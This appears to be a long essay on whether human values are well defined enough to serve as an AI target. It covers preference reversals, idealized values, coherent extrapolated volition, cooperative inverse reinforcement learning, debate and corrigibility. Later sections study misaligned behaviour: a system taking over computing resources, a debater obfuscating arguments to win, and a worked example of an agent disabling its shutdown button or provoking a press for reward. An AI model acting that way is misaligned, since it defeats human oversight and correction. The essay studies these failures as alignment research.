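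If both answers came from the same underlying values, the students would ask more for the bet they had chosen. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but then usually asked more for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet, while 144 never made the opposite reversal. Two further experiments changed the conditions:

| Experiment | Conditions | Reversals after choosing the safe bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
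|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 students, selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

In the third experiment, the students made every decision three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. Results from the 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment support this. Making the long shot's prize larger relative to the safe bet's led more students to price the long shot higher, but had almost no effect on which bet they chose.

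The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the psychologists' results as applied to economics. They let students say they were indifferent, and paid some of them for one randomly picked decision so that earlier winnings could not influence later answers. Of the choices for the safe bet, 56% led to a reversal when no money depended on the answers, and 70% led to one when money did. They wrote that the data suggested "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even the simplest human choices.

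That conclusion may be too strong. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price the bets in repeated auctions with feedback. By the fifth round, reversals in the usual direction were no more common than reversals in the opposite direction. Collins and James (2015) describe the phenomenon as robust to Grether and Plott's variations but say that Cox and Grether reduced it. People can evidently learn to give consistent answers in markets, but this does not show that those answers were their real values all along, since the auction may have created a new preference.

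Someone who defines values by choice could also reply that the prices are mistaken. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this by asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. If a person priced the long shot above the cash but chose the cash, she had overpriced the long shot by the standard of her own choices. Such overpricing accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals, and only about one in ten came from circular choices.

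But choices also depend on how the options are described. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second. Only 22% chose the first. If values are whatever choices reveal, we need a further reason to count one of these descriptions as the right one.

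Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behavior alone cannot separate a person's values from her errors, because many combinations of the two produce exactly the same actions. The proof concerns only what can be learned from behavior, so it would hold even for a robot whose goal was written in its code, where anyone could read it. A separate claim is that there are no values to find. If that is correct, even a complete record of a person's brain would not settle what her values are.

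### What a person says she wants

Asking people questions may clear up some of the confusion. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would disappoint him. A couple of questions would reveal that he wants whichever box holds the diamond.

Some conflicts survive any number of questions. After one of their experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet three times out of three. It had a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and he priced it at 400. The long shot had an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and his final price for it was 550. Writing S for the safe bet and L for the long shot, his answers were

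S ≻ L ∼ 550 ≻ 400 ∼ S,

where ≻ means "is better than" and ∼ means "is worth the same as". Taken together, they imply that the safe bet is better than itself.

Lichtenstein showed him how he could lose points this way. He would pay her 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and then sell her the safe bet for 401 points. He would have neither bet and 149 fewer points, and they could repeat the trades. The student saw the problem at once. He could fix it by lowering his price for the long shot to 399 or by choosing the long shot instead. He rejected the lower price because it would only make him look rational and wasn't what the bet was worth to him. He also said he wouldn't be any happier playing the long shot.

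The student knew all the odds and understood the inconsistency, but still agreed with each of his answers. If we had to program a machine with how much he truly valued the long shot, neither his choices nor his own account of them would give us a number. This was one student in one interview, and he said he would need a lot more time to think it over.

### What she would want with full information

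A definition based on idealization gives him that time by identifying his true values with what he would want if he had all the relevant information and had reflected on it. It handles Fred's case well, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. It also explains how we can be wrong about our own values.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021). On the view he discusses, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have the right attitude toward it after some process of idealization. The word "because" means that her idealized attitudes make the thing valuable, so she is not like an expert detecting values that already exist.

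Fred's case is easy because his goal stays the same and we only correct a belief about how to reach it. Yudkowsky gives a harder example, in which Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's deeper wish does not include killing Steve. Nearly everyone would want a machine to reach the same verdict, but it depends on more than facts. As Carlsmith points out, the wish to kill and the wish not to have that wish are both just desires, and we need some reason to give the second priority.

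Philosophers had found problems with full information well before this. David Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) asks how someone could learn enough to compare all the lives open to her. Descriptions might not be enough, since she may have to live a life to know what it is like. Someone who remembers living in New York, for example, can't experience the life of an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. We could erase her memories before each life and restore them all at the end, but she would have to judge every life from one point of view, and Sobel doubts that any single point of view could do them all justice. He also suggests that a being that capable might see her ordinary life much as we see life after a severe brain injury, and wish it to end.

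Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), argues that the process would also change who is judging. What a person can appreciate depends partly on her character. A timid person might have to become bold to appreciate every life, and little of her original outlook might remain by the end. Even if the person she became had definite wishes, the original person could reasonably ask why those wishes should count as hers.

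Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world consists of light bouncing among tiny machines in patterns that no human can understand, and it tells him that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have understood something precious that he can't, or it may simply have developed alien tastes. We can't tell which by checking whether it kept his values, because by definition his values are whatever the right process produces.

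So a person's true values depend on which process is the right one. An example from Carlsmith suggests that full information is not a neutral choice. He describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may consider the novel brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will think it opened her eyes. If full information includes reading this novel, her true values are egoistic under that definition.

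If each person chooses the process according to her present attitudes, those attitudes may be mistaken, or may conflict as much as the wishes the process was supposed to sort out. If we use her idealized attitudes instead, we need to know which idealization produced them. Requiring only that the process end with a person who approves of it would also allow successful brainwashing.

### When the order of arguments matters

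Suppose Ruth is writing her will and has to decide between her nephew and a charity that prevents malaria. She knows all the facts about both. Argument A is that a child's life matters equally wherever the child lives, so the money should go where it will do the most good. Argument B is that devotion to particular people is part of a good life, and someone who treats her nephew as one claimant among millions overlooks this.

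If Ruth hears A first, she accepts it and sees her attachment to her nephew as an understandable bias. When she hears B later, she takes it as an eloquent description of that bias. If she hears B first, she accepts that family ties matter in their own right, and A then seems to leave that out. She ends up with a stable view either way, and going over the arguments again only makes her more confident.

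A small model shows how this works. Ruth's leaning is a number that starts at 0. It is positive when she favors the charity and negative when she favors her nephew. An argument moves the number 2 points toward its side if she is neutral or already leans that way, and 1 point if she leans the other way.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second | After a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
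| A, then B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B, then A | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

The gap grows with each round, so more reflection makes the disagreement worse. If every argument always moved Ruth by 2, she would finish at 0 in either order. Whether order matters therefore depends on how she weighs arguments, and people may disagree about the right way to weigh them.

For a factual question, we would call order dependence an error. Suppose A and B are pieces of evidence about some hypothesis H. By the rules of probability, the support for H after both is proportional to

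P(H) · P(A | H) · P(B | A, H) = P(H) · P(A and B | H),

and the right-hand side doesn't depend on which came first. But this calculation needs a hypothesis that is true or false whatever Ruth ends up thinking. If her values are whatever she would want after reflection, there is no such hypothesis, and the rules of probability can't tell us which of the two Ruths went wrong.

A computer with unlimited power could simulate both versions of Ruth perfectly, and it would find that one chose the charity and the other chose the nephew. Averaging their preferences gives 0, which means indifference, but neither version is indifferent. Ruth's true wish is then underdetermined in the same way that x and y are in x + y = 10.

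I think the most informative way to describe Ruth's values is as a set of answers, because this keeps what the two Ruths agree on and shows exactly which question is still open. Neither Ruth would burn the money or leave it to a swindler, and calling the target undefined would discard that agreement. We could also define her values relative to a procedure, so that "Ruth's values when A comes first" and "Ruth's values when B comes first" each have one definite meaning. This is accurate, but somebody still has to pick the procedure.

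### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It includes only the wishes that converge when extrapolated this way and on which people agree. He proposed it as a starting point for a superintelligent AI system, which could later replace it with anything humanity preferred.

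He names three things that can go wrong. A wish has distance if it would be hard to explain to the person now. It has muddle if it contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't get one. It has spread if the outcome is unpredictable, as when there is a 30% chance that she will want a banana tomorrow.

Spread covers difficulties that need different remedies. Yudkowsky says the 30% may reflect real randomness, an unknown fact or a calculation that would take too long. A faster computer would help with the calculation but not with the randomness. Ruth's will poses a different difficulty, because we can predict exactly what she would decide in either order and still not know which decision to count.

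The proposal also doesn't specify its central step. The system takes a model of Fred's brain, does what Yudkowsky calls "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. This resembles the imaginary philosopher's chess program, which needed a measure of "ideal goodness" that nobody had specified. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and says that some of the remaining problems "may be impossible or ill-defined". Christiano later tried to supply the missing step with a formal definition based on simulated deliberation.

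Defining wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser is circular. Yudkowsky's answer is to ask how we would define it if we knew more and thought faster, use that definition to ask again, and continue until the answer stops changing. Whether this gives a unique answer depends on the process. If we repeatedly take the square root of any positive number, we always approach 1. If we repeatedly square it, the result depends on the starting number, since 0.99 shrinks toward 0 and 1.01 grows without limit.

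He accepts that reflection may be of the second kind, and that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could affect where it ends. He doesn't mind several stable endpoints, as long as they all lead to a good place to live. But this assumes we can recognize a good place to live without the procedure, which was supposed to tell us what one is.

Combining different people's values also requires choosing how to weigh strong preferences against weak ones. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If each person in the minority counts five times as much as each person in the majority, the majority wins by 60 to 50, but at seven times as much, the minority wins by 70 to 60. Deciding between these weights would require a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, which the essay doesn't provide.

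Yudkowsky's proposed safeguards show how a system might act when only part of the answer is clear. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the system would stop or ask a programmer. It would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He sees this as a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to make them fill their lives with them. By the time he published the essay, he doubted whether his rules about agreement belonged in the starting procedure.

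### Whether there is a fact to find

Realists about value, who hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants, can explain why we idealize people's attitudes. Better information helps people track the facts about value, just as a working watch helps them track the time. David Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that people who think our attitudes create value have no comparable reason to prefer informed attitudes to uninformed ones.

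Realists can also use Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday. He need not be inconsistent or wrong about any ordinary fact. Yet he seems to be making a mistake, and realists can say that he is, because agony is just as bad on Tuesdays.

If they are right, at least one of Ruth's two conflicting endpoints may be mistaken, and the order dependence is evidence of a flaw in her reasoning. The question could then be well defined even if nobody knew how to answer it, just as 561 was composite before anyone had a fast test for primes. But the realist has replaced "the human's true values" with "what is truly valuable", which might be something no human wants. Realism also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since the nephew and the charity might be equally good or impossible to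 compare.

Constructivists think an answer is correct because the right procedure produces it. John Rawls gave the example of people who place a series of fair bets. Whatever distribution results is fair, and there is no separate standard for judging it. Sharon Street applies a similar idea to values. She argues that a person has reason to do whatever follows from her own attitudes together with the facts. The nature of valuing provides some of the rules for what follows. For example, someone who says she values her health above everything but refuses to take any step to protect it does not really value it that way.

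Their best reply is that each person's own standards decide which procedure to use, so nobody has to impose one from outside. This works to the extent that people have such standards. If Ruth believes that she should hear the case for her family first, B comes first. But people rarely have settled views about how to reflect. Carlsmith suspects that the method someone prefers may vary with the weather, what she ate for breakfast or which books she happened to read first. A constructivist can accept that nothing more determines the answer in such cases, but then "true values" has no single meaning there.

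Even so, much about a person's values may be definite. We can count something as part of Ruth's values if every acceptable procedure agrees on it, and leave the rest open. Carlsmith observes that hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to maximize the amount of helium in the universe or eat as many bricks as possible. If they all reject torturing cats, he has good reason to think that doing so would be a mistake for him, however much they disagree about other things.

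How much this settles depends on which procedures we accept. A blow to the head could make someone love bricks, so we have to exclude it, and most people would also exclude brainwashing. The egoist novel is a harder case. Accepting more procedures can only shrink the area of agreement, so a person's values could be largely determinate if we accept few procedures and mostly open if we accept many. Christiano faced the same difficulty in deciding which accounts of a computation's beliefs were reasonable.

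Different ways of reflecting are also less likely to lead to the same answer on unfamiliar questions. Most will lead Ruth to conclude that she shouldn't burn her money, because many of her present concerns bear on that choice, but few of them bear on whether to replace puppies with patterns of light. An AI system that helps with wills and medical decisions might therefore deal mostly with questions that have definite answers, while one that redesigned civilization would not.

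Carlsmith ends up treating his idealized selves as advisers rather than authorities. A friend of his worried that his own idealized self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could still reject that self, since what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. On this view, Ruth partly creates her values when she makes up her mind. A machine that decided for her would take away a choice that was hers to make, without having misread her values. This is one reason people propose leaving such questions to her future self.

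### Replacing preferences as the target

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, questions whether preferences should be the target at all. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, so a ranking of options leaves out much of what matters. If Ruth ranks the charity above her nephew, the ranking alone doesn't show whether she believes in impartiality or has just quarreled with him. A utility function also has to rank every pair of options, but people may have values they can't measure on one scale.

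They also deny that a rational agent has to maximize a utility function. Someone can leave two options unranked without falling into the student's trap. Suppose Ruth has no preference between a painting and a piano, and an extra $10 would not give her one. She might trade the painting for the piano and later refuse to trade the piano for the painting plus $10. This is not irrational, and she can avoid losing money by never accepting something clearly worse than what she has already given up. A correct description of her preferences may therefore have gaps, and a value learner that filled them in would then be adding preferences she does not have.

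Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of preferences. The people those systems affect would negotiate and agree on the standards. Doctors and lawyers already follow professional rules in this way, and their patients and clients don't first have to agree on what makes a life go well.

"Full-Stack Alignment", a 2025 paper by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, develops the idea by calling for "thick models of value", which would have enough structure to distinguish a person's lasting values from passing preferences. This could help with someone who keeps scrolling through videos and wishes she didn't. It would help less with Ruth, because both of her possible views are lasting.

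In "Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment", Sydney Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements people would reach under good conditions, using shortcuts when a full negotiation would take too long. The shortcuts address a computational difficulty, but using them assumes that there is an agreement to approximate. Bargaining theory provides several exact rules for dividing the gains from an agreement, and these rules can give different results. To say how accurate a shortcut was, we would first have to choose a rule or show that the choice makes little difference.

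In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that rational people would converge on a single ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. They propose that AI systems follow the norms that fit each setting, and that communities manage their lasting disagreements instead of waiting for them to disappear. This approach doesn't need a final account of anyone's true values, but it leaves open what to do when a community's norms are unjust, or when two communities with different norms have to share one system.

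## If human values are well defined, can a machine compute what they require?

We could not settle what Ruth truly wanted in her will because people can disagree about which process of reflection should count. We could choose one process and define her values as whatever it produces. A machine would then have a definite target, but working out what that target requires might still take more computation than anyone has.

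### A utility function that nobody could run

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean giving an AI system a procedure for working out what is good, instead of a list of good things. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, defined such a procedure mathematically. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions.

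The definition starts from recordings of one person's brain. H is the mathematical model that best explains the recordings, which a brute-force search would find. T is an idealized computer with no limits on memory or speed, and H can give it instructions and read the results. *formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, says the simulated person would probably use T to make a pleasant place to live and create a community of colleagues. They could then think for as long as they liked about what should be done. The process finally outputs a number, U, and the AI system's only goal is to maximize U.

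The AI system does not interact directly with this calculation, but it can still influence the result. The simulated people can use T to simulate the outside world, including the AI system, and choose a higher U if the system behaves well in that simulation.

This passes Winer's type test, since H, T and the rule for reading off U are all mathematical objects. But U would have no value if the simulated person accidentally gave T a program that never stops. T could cancel any program after a fixed time, such as a million years, but the people inside may eventually need longer than any limit we set in advance. One reader suggested letting T answer whether a given program will ever stop. No real computer could do that for every program, but a definition can use an uncomputable function as long as the function is exactly defined.

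Nobody could find U by following the definition, because the search for H would have to cover far too many possible models. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. We still know a lot about that number, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers in that range is prime. Christiano hoped that an AI system could reason about U in much the same way.

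### Reasoning about U without running it

We expect that someone who had thought for centuries about what is good would still object to torture. A system that could follow any reasoning we can follow would therefore expect U to be low if it tortured people. It could reach this conclusion without simulating that person.

One reader objected by slightly changing the definition. The system gets only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, which is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The definition of H now starts with a search for the recordings that match the hash. If the hash is long enough to rule out any other match, U is the same number as before, but the system can no longer learn anything about the person from the definition.

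So two definitions of the same target can differ completely in how much they help a machine with limited computing power. The original definition might not help much more in practice, because an early system may be unable to turn even plain recordings into a usable model of a person.

The reply was that the system could look outside the definition. People already predict each other, so the system could borrow their methods or ask them. The reader doubted that asking would work, because nobody knows how to formalize a word like "torture". The system would have to match the human concept to something in its own model of the world, which is the translation problem from ELK.

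A system might also conclude that it needs far more computing power to work out U, and take over everything within reach to get it. To avoid this, it would have to understand early on that taking over would make U low.

Fixing the target in this way also hides choices inside the definition. One, raised in the blog post, is whether the model of the brain should get hungry. Hunger makes people think less clearly and act less charitably, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes them care about others. *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, another LessWrong post, objects that Christiano formalized handing the work to simulated people, not the work itself. These objections are reasons to doubt that even an exact calculation of U would tell us what people value, although U is still well defined.

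### A game with a hidden reward

People can also help a machine learn what they want while it works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a human and a robot. At each step t, both see the state of the world, s_t. The human takes an action a_t^H and the robot takes an action a_t^R. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each value in a set Θ. Both try to maximize the same quantity, the expected value of

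Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to want soup or salad, and a robot is helping her cook. She fetches one ingredient, then the robot fetches another. Tomatoes are worth 3 points to her because both dishes need them. Stock is worth 2 points if she wants soup, lettuce is worth 2 if she wants salad, and either is worth nothing in the wrong dish. The robot earns 10 points for both of them if it fetches something for the right dish and 0 otherwise. The table shows four of her nine possible rules for choosing an ingredient, assuming the robot knows which rule she is following.

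| If she wants soup | If she wants salad | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 8 |
| Stock | Lettuce | 12 |
| Tomatoes | Lettuce | 12.5 |
| Stock | Tomatoes | 12.5 |

If she took the most valuable ingredient each time, she would always take tomatoes, and the robot would have to guess the dish. She does better by sometimes giving up a point to show the robot what she wants. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that older methods assumed a person demonstrating a task was simply doing it as well as possible.

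The two best rules give tomatoes opposite meanings. If tomatoes mean soup to the woman but salad to the robot, the pair scores only 7.5, even if the robot correctly reads lettuce as salad. The game's optimal solution therefore assumes that they have already agreed on a convention and that she follows it perfectly.

### How hard is the game?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the game by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. The coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, lettuce if you want salad". This leaves only one decision-maker, so the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent plans without seeing the whole state. Each complete state combines s and θ, so there are |S| · |Θ| complete states, where |S| is the number of world states.

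In the cooking game, θ is the only private information. In a general game between two cooperating agents, however, each may have made observations that the other has not seen. The coordinator then has to track every possible history of private observations, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time.

With five actions for each player and ten possible values of θ, however, the human has 5^10 possible rules and the robot has 5 actions, which makes about 49 million combinations at every step. Malik and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that exact POMDP methods take time exponential in the number of these combinations, so they work only for very small games. For each plan the robot might follow, their method finds the human's best action separately for each value of θ, which takes 50 comparisons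 instead of the nearly 10 million needed to check every rule.

Complexity theorists have classified the general planning problems that these games resemble. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finite-horizon POMDP planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a "yes" answer in exponential time, given the right evidence. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that planning for two cooperating agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time method can solve a NEXP-complete problem. This is widely believed to be true of PSPACE-complete problems too, but nobody has proved it.

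Both results concern whether some policy reaches a given expected reward in a limited number of steps, at most the number of states. They assume that the input lists every state, action and probability in a table. If the agent acts forever, the question can become uncomputable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for POMDPs, even with discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. But with discounting, a program can approximate the best value as closely as we like, because rewards far enough in the future hardly matter.

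Reducing the human–robot game to a POMDP can show only that the game is no harder than the POMDP, so it doesn't prove that the game is PSPACE-complete. The POMDP's table may also be exponentially larger than the game's, since it has a separate entry for every rule. If the game has a limited number of steps, we can avoid storing the whole table by exploring one line of play at a time and writing each rule as a list with one entry for each θ. This needs only polynomial memory, so the game is in PSPACE, but it could still be much easier than the hardest problems there.

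Some versions of the game are easy to solve. If the human can reveal θ on the first move without losing any reward, the players face an ordinary planning problem with a known goal, which a program can solve in time polynomial in the size of the table. Hiding the reward is therefore not enough to make the game hard, and the difficulty also depends on how much reward the human loses by explaining what she wants and how many possible values of θ the table has to list.

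### The cost of reaching agreement

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies how much communication humans and AI systems need to reach agreement. In the simplest case, a human and a robot consider one task with D possible states. A function f gives each state a value from 0 to 1, and both want to estimate its average. They start with different information and may give the states different probabilities. They take turns sending messages, such as their current estimates, and each rules out the states in which the other would have sent something else. They count as agreeing when their estimates differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

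Nayebi proves that, up to a constant factor,

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages are enough. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the right-hand term is 10,000. But if 100 yes-or-no features describe the state, D is 2^100. Ignoring the constant, two agents exchanging a billion messages per second would then need 40 trillion years.

The D term appears because the agents may start with different probabilities. Scott Aaronson had already shown that two agents who start with the same probabilities need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. With the same ε and δ, this is about 1,000 messages. A common starting point is a very strong assumption, as Nayebi says, because even two people rarely share one. But people have some familiarity with how others see things, and a robot that had learned from a great deal of human writing would too.

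These figures are upper bounds, so a better protocol might use fewer messages. But Nayebi also gives a lower bound, which implies that every protocol needs exponentially many messages when the number of tasks or agents is exponential. For example, if there is a separate task for every combination of 100 yes-or-no features, and each task needs at least one message of its own, the agents must exchange at least 2^100 messages. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the robot cannot work out something it has no information about.

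Most of the model's assumptions favor the agents, who are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, understand each other's messages perfectly and know what the other could initially distinguish. Nayebi therefore treats the model as a best case. His protocol for agents with limited computing power and noisy messages is exponentially slower.

The counting argument also requires the tasks to be mostly unrelated, which makes the problem harder. Someone who dislikes cruelty doesn't have to send a message about every possible cruel act. If a few concerns explain most of what a person wants, a robot that understands those concerns can handle many tasks it has never asked about. The lower bound still shows that no protocol can learn an arbitrary list of unrelated preferences with little communication.

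Agreement doesn't guarantee that the robot has learned the human's values. The definition treats the two agents alike, so it would also count as agreement if the human gave up her own estimate and adopted the robot's.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

If the machine can work out much more than a person can, the person also needs a way to check its claims. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The judge doesn't have to solve the whole problem, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for the judge to check.

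Suppose debater A claims to know the sum of 2^20 numbers (about a million). The judge can add two numbers but has no time to add a million. A splits the list in half and gives a sum for each half, and the judge checks that the two sums add up to the original total. If the total was wrong, at least one of these sums must be wrong too. Debater B picks a half with a wrong sum, and A splits that half. After 20 rounds, a single number is left, which the judge can look up.

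Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. Such questions include whether a cooking game with a limited number of steps has a plan worth at least 12 points. But perfect play may take an enormous amount of computation, so the result does not make these problems tractable for real debaters.

Beth Barnes described how debate could fail because of what she called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a number x is the product of two enormous primes, but A claims it is prime. A divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. Exactly one of these claims is false. B can use a Fermat test to show that x is composite, but the test doesn't show which range contains the factor. If B has to name the false claim, it can only guess, and A will usually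 win. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so questioning A more closely would not help.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has B estimate the probability that each claim is true, instead of naming the false one. B can assign 99.9% to the claim about every range. A then has to challenge one of these estimates, but unless A can find the range with the factor, no estimate looks wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points. If A hides the error among 1,000 smaller ranges in the next round, B's estimate will be off by at most one in a million. B's estimates only have to be good enough that A, with its limited computing power, can't tell them from the truth.

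Small doubts of this kind add up. If we treat the 1,000 claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so A's argument no longer establishes that x is prime. But B could raise the same doubts if x really were prime. The main theorem therefore assumes stability, which roughly means that the conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of the individual steps change slightly. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. To convince the judge that x is prime, a debater needs an argument that does not depend on 1,000 uncertain claims all being true.

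It is unclear how many arguments about values are stable. A case for a medical treatment may rest on several reasons that each support it, so a small doubt about one hardly matters, whereas a long plan can fail if any one of its steps fails. Debate also requires a judge who answers the final small question correctly. If the judge's answer depends, like Ruth's, on which argument she hears first, we again have to stipulate a standard for which answer is right.

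### From hard models to ordinary decisions

People act on their values every day with brains that use about 20 watts. When Ruth buys her nephew a birthday present, she considers what he would like, what she can afford and whether his parents would mind, and she decides within an hour. A friend who knew her well could often guess her choice. No theorem about partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) can show that a machine would need more computation than exists to guess as well as the friend.

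Complexity classes describe how the required computation grows with the size of a problem, so we can infer little from them about how hard a problem of a given size is. Someone can solve a logic puzzle with ten clauses by hand, although such puzzles are NP-complete in general. No one could multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though the number of steps grows only polynomially. The results about cooperative games and POMDPs also concern exact solutions in the worst case. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that exact solutions are hard to obtain in practice but that the model can still be a basis for practical methods.

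Ruth's everyday choices are less useful as evidence about her idealized values, meaning what she would conclude after centuries of thinking with an unlimited computer. No one has ever done this. Her own brain doesn't compute these values, and her choices are only evidence of what they might be. We could instead define her values as the ones she acts on now. A brain can compute those, but they include mistakes that reflection was supposed to remove. The difficulty of the problem depends largely on which definition we choose, as it does with the different definitions of knowledge in ELK.

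A machine might approximate the idealized target instead, but how safe that is depends on where the approximation is wrong. Suppose U gives each outcome a score and the machine uses an estimate, U′. If U′ is within 0.01 of U for every outcome, the outcome with the highest estimate has a true score at most 0.02 below the best possible. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because U′ could be accurate for almost every outcome and still rate a terrible one highest. A machine that searches widely for the highest estimate is likely to find that outcome, much as the SmartVault's search can find actions that fool the camera.

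## Is corrigibility undefined, contradictory or only unfinished?

A machine that acts on a slightly wrong estimate of what people want will do less harm if they can still correct it or switch it off. A corrigible machine would let them do so even if nobody ever worked out what they truly wanted. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of corrigibility, and several mathematical results make it look impossible, even though it seems a simpler target than human values because everyone knows what it means to switch off a machine.

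### The 2015 requirements

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible system. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It should not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they have broken. It should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

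They then study shutdown on its own, as the simplest form of correction. Their agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The programmers have a utility function for its normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine these into one function, U, so that the agent

1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent this,
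3. has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it,
4. builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too, and
5. otherwise maximizes U_N.

Soares and colleagues did not know of any function that meets all five conditions.

### Paying an agent not to care

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 if it keeps running and 1 if it shuts down. There is a 10% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button reduces the agent's reward by 2. If it disables the button, it gets 98 for certain. If it doesn't, it gets 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1 on average, so it disables the button.

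A larger reward for shutting down would help, but only within a certain range. If the reward is below 80, the agent still disables the button. If it is above about 102, the agent would give up 2 units of reward to make sure someone presses the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The safe range narrows as the agent loses less by interfering. If it loses only 0.1, the reward for shutting down has to be between 99 and about 100.1.

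Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, sets the amount automatically. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N. If somebody does, its utility is U_S + f(a), where a is what the agent did beforehand and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E is the expected value. In the example, f(a) is 100 − 1 = 99, so the agent gets 100 whether or not it shuts down. It now leaves the button alone, because 100 is more than 98.

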